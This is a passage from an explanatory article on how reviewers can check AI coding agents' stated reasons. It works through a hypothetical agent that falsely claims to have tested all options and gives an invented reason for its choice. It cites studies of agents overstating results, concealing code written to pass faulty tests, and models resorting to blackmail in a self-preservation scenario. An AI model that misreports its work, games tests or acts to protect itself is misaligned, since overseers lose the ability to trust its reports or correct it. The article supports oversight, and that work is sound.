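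They also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and only 12% gave a faulty technical explanation. For example, one agent said a particular component was the reason an audio program made no sound, although its tests had not ruled out the others. The true share of faulty explanations may be higher, because the sample includes only claims that users challenged, and a user who soon notices that a program still fails may never question a plausible explanation of why.

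The cache may still be a good choice, even though the agent gave bad reasons for it. A database lookup is only 1 millisecond under the limit, and more traffic could easily push it over. If the manager would rather pay 720 dollars a year than move every session later, the cache is sensible. But this is the reviewer's argument. Nothing in the trace shows that the agent considered growth in traffic, so the reviewer can accept the code and still send the record back.

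An accurate record would have told the reviewer what the agent did and did not know:

> We will keep sessions in a separate cache. The task description requires that a lookup take at most 5 milliseconds and that sessions survive a restart of the web server. A cache lookup takes 1 millisecond, averaged over 1,000 lookups with the final code (step 31 of the trace). We did not time the database, which may be fast enough, and we rejected server memory without a test because a restart empties it. The manager needs to decide whether to accept the cache, which costs 60 dollars a month and is one more service to run. We should reconsider the cache if the database meets the limit and the manager does not expect traffic to grow.

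The case for the cache is weaker in this version, but the reviewer can see from it that the next step is to time the database. Once the reviewer has timed it and the manager has decided, the team can add the 4 milliseconds and the argument about growth. The team should date the addition and name its author, so that later readers do not mistake the argument for the agent's original reason.

Yang and colleagues propose a similar format, in which an agent states which version it tested, under what conditions, where the evidence is and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent started a plugin in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. In their format, the agent would report the 19 milliseconds and add that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

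They also warn against too much caution. If an agent withdrew its whole claim about testing, it would no longer be wrong, but the reviewer would lose a useful measurement of the cache. They have not yet tested whether their format helps readers make better decisions.

### Running the task again

Even the accurate record does not show why the agent picked the cache. A reviewer can investigate the reason the way researchers test faithfulness, by running the task many times in fresh sessions and then changing one condition.

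Suppose the agent picks the cache in 19 of 20 runs when the speed limit is 5 milliseconds, and in 18 of 20 after the reviewer relaxes the limit to 50. If the agent usually chose the cache because it expected the database to miss the limit, it should have chosen the database much more often at 50 milliseconds. The result suggests that the limit had little influence, and that the agent used "The database was too slow" to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

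Twenty runs are not many, though. By a standard statistical estimate, the results are compatible with no effect, but also with the relaxed limit reducing the agent's preference for the cache by as much as 25 percentage points.

Even exact percentages would not show whether the choice depended on the strict limit in the run that produced the record. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows how to use frequencies to bound the probability that a cause was necessary in a single case. If 19 of 20 runs would end with a cache under the strict limit and 18 would under the relaxed one, at least one of the 19 must switch to the database when the limit changes. At most two can, because only two runs end with the database under the relaxed limit. The probability that the original choice depended on the strict limit is therefore between 1 in 19 and 2 in 19, or about 5% to 11%. Although this is unlikely,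 the original run may have been one in which it did.

Speed could also have been the agent's real reason even if the choice did not depend on it. In the original run, the agent may have rejected the database because it believed lookups would be too slow. Under the relaxed limit, it might have rejected the database for another reason, such as the extra load. The reviewer would see the same choice both times and wrongly conclude that speed had not been a reason.

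A further obstacle is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between what a model does after a change and what it would have written in one particular run if that change had been made and the random draws had stayed the same. It proposes a way to infer those draws and reuse them, but this requires the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, which users of commercial agents usually cannot see. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that reconstructions of this type always make the originally chosen word more likely, so they may understate how much would have changed.

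The 20 runs under the original limit are needed because agents behave differently from run to run even when nothing changes. For *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. According to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a single pair of runs cannot establish what one action contributed.

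*ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this comparison. It restores a run to the moment before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also restores the run and repeats the original action, to see how often the agent would have succeeded without the change.

The reviewer should also vary the wording of the task. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026), Claude produced very consistent designs from any one prompt but different designs when the researchers paraphrased it. Some of the consistent designs repeatedly left out important relationships between parts of the system, so 19 matching choices do not show that the choice is correct.

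In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used repeated runs to test how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its decision. In their fictional scenario, models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. They had the model continue 100 times from each sentence in a chain of thought. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

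The same researchers found that sentences they wrote and inserted into the reasoning usually changed little, while sentences the model might have produced at that point had larger effects. This suggests that a reviewer would learn more by changing the speed limit in the task description, where the agent would normally read it, than by inserting a remark into its chain of thought.

If relaxing the limit makes no difference, the reviewer can try other explanations. Suppose the shop's code contains an unused cache module from an old project, and after the reviewer deletes it, the agent chooses the cache 6 times in 20 instead of 19. The module would then explain the choice better than anything in the record. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this kind of influence. Agents writing code to select which function to run used a dictionary lookup by default, but never when the existing code consistently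 used another method.

Forty runs would cost 46 dollars at the 1.15 dollars per task that Gloaguen and colleagues report for one Claude model. That is too much for a minor decision but reasonable for one that adds a permanent monthly bill. The team can also use the results to judge the agent's next few storage decisions, at least until the model changes.

### Asking for records that are easier to check

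Teams can tell an agent what its record must contain, and even a simple request can bring out information the agent would otherwise omit. Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that agents that had written special code to satisfy a faulty test admitted it in all 55 cases when asked for a final report, but almost never did so without being asked.

A team can fix the criteria before the agent compares any options, which makes it harder for the agent to pick a favourite and then choose criteria that suit it. The web shop's team could save the speed limit, the restart requirement and the budget in a file before the agent starts, so that version control would show any later change. Ghosh used a stricter version of this in research, registering the rules and prompts in advance and using software that would not start a paid run if they no longer matched the registered versions.

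The closest evidence comes from research on AI judges that score other models' work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that locking the scoring criteria makes judges more consistent, but that irrelevant criteria make their judgements of coding tasks worse, so adding criteria doesn't always help. Consistent scoring also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, because an agent could still make its choice first and then fill in the scores to match.

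Criteria also need careful wording. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a tool that extracts yes-or-no questions from an agent's session and notes where each came from. The answer should be yes for any correct solution, not only the agent's. "Do sessions survive a restart?" passes this test, but "Do sessions expire from the cache?" assumes that the solution uses a cache. Designers sometimes discover requirements only while they work, so the team should allow new criteria but mark them as late additions.

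Another option is to link each claim to a test result or a step in the trace. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly than the other practices. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a tool that judges whether an agent has met a list of requirements. One part of Sauron collects evidence and proposes claims, each with the location of its source. Another part retrieves the source and checks the claim against it. Software compares exact values, and a separate model assesses interpretations and is given only the claim and the cited passage. Each verdict comes with a list of the evidence behind it.

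Sanayei's team planted faults in 637 agent runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other tools that received the full trace detected 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%. In a separate test, Sauron's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.81 when it had only the final state of the system. Detecting the faults reliably therefore required both the trace and a careful search of it. The agents were doing personal-assistant tasks, such as updating a spending report, so the figures may not apply to software design.

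Yang and colleagues tested a detector on coding agents' reports. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the model underlying the detector was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The detector was sometimes too strict. It rejected a claim that installing some packages had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though installation normally creates it. The researchers designed the detector around their own categories and scored it against their own labels, so another team might get lower figures.

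In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a model translates an agent's explanation of code into precise logical statements, which are easier to check than ordinary prose.

The team should ask for the same measurement of every option that meets the basic requirements, because a reviewer cannot compare the options if the rationale links to a test of only one.

The team can also ask the agent to state what would reverse its choice. In the flawed record, the agent might have written, "We would choose the database if lookups took less than 5 milliseconds." The reviewer's first measurement would then have shown that lookups were already that fast, so the agent should have chosen the database by its own criterion.

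Such a condition may be a good rule for the team even if it doesn't accurately describe the agent. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than 1.5 million dollars. Each model then had to change the details of the house so that its prediction would be the opposite. The researchers gave each model the altered details in a new session to check whether its prediction changed.

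The changes usually worked, but they were often far larger than necessary. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%.

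An agent might therefore say it would switch to the database if lookups took 1 millisecond, when 3 milliseconds would have been enough. Or it might say it would switch at 3 milliseconds, when it would still choose the cache. The team can test the stated condition in fresh sessions, as in the repeated-run check. In the invented runs, the agent kept choosing the cache when the limit was 50 milliseconds, so a promise to choose any database that met the limit would not describe its behaviour. The team could still adopt that promise as its own policy.

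Agents already write some conditions of this kind unprompted. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports repeated runs in which Claude Code chose tools for four small projects. In 16 of its 28 recorded choices for caching, the agent wrote a simple cache itself, and each time it named Redis, a widely used cache service, as the replacement. In one note, it recommended switching when the application had more than one worker process, a condition a team can easily check. The company behind the study sells similar tests to software vendors, and the study did not track whether anyone acted on the notes.

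### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some of these practices only in settings quite different from design review:

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Checking claims against the trace and the results | Tested on coding reports and personal-assistant tasks |
| Asking for a final report | Tested on programming tasks with faulty tests |
| Repeating a run with one condition changed | Tested in research on models, but not as a routine part of review |
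| Fixing the criteria first | Tested with AI judges, but not with agents making design decisions |
| Stating what would reverse the choice | Tested with simple predictions, where the stated changes were often too large or too small |
| Evidence tables, confidence cards, shared decision logs and verifiable traces | Proposed only |

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a table with columns for each claim, its evidence, any caveat and its status, such as "partial" or "unsupported". The table is meant for research papers but would suit the cache record as well. "I tested all three options" would get the status "unsupported", with a note that the trace contains one test.

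*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that when maintainers rejected agents' pull requests for poor design, the requests often gave no reasons for the design. It recommends attaching a "confidence card" that lists the agent's plan, its main assumptions, the alternatives it considered and any known edge cases. The card would show the reviewer where to look, but the agent could fill it with false claims as easily as any other record.

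GitLab's *Decision log* describes a planned feature of the company's software development platform that would store decisions for both people and agents. An agent would receive the log whenever it started to plan a task. Each entry would have a description, status, author and date, but no separate field for evidence or rejected options. If a false reason entered the log, later agents might treat it as established.

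Checks that rely on the trace also require that nobody has altered it. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common format for records of agents' conversations, with evidence that each record matches what happened. This evidence would show that the agent ran the test in step 31, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether it was the right test.

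Few reviewers have time to check every claim. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that determine what a team accepts, merges or deploys. In the cache record, that means timing the database first, because its supposed slowness was the only reason given for paying 60 dollars a month. The false claim about testing all three options matters less to this decision but is a good reason to check the agent's next report more closely.
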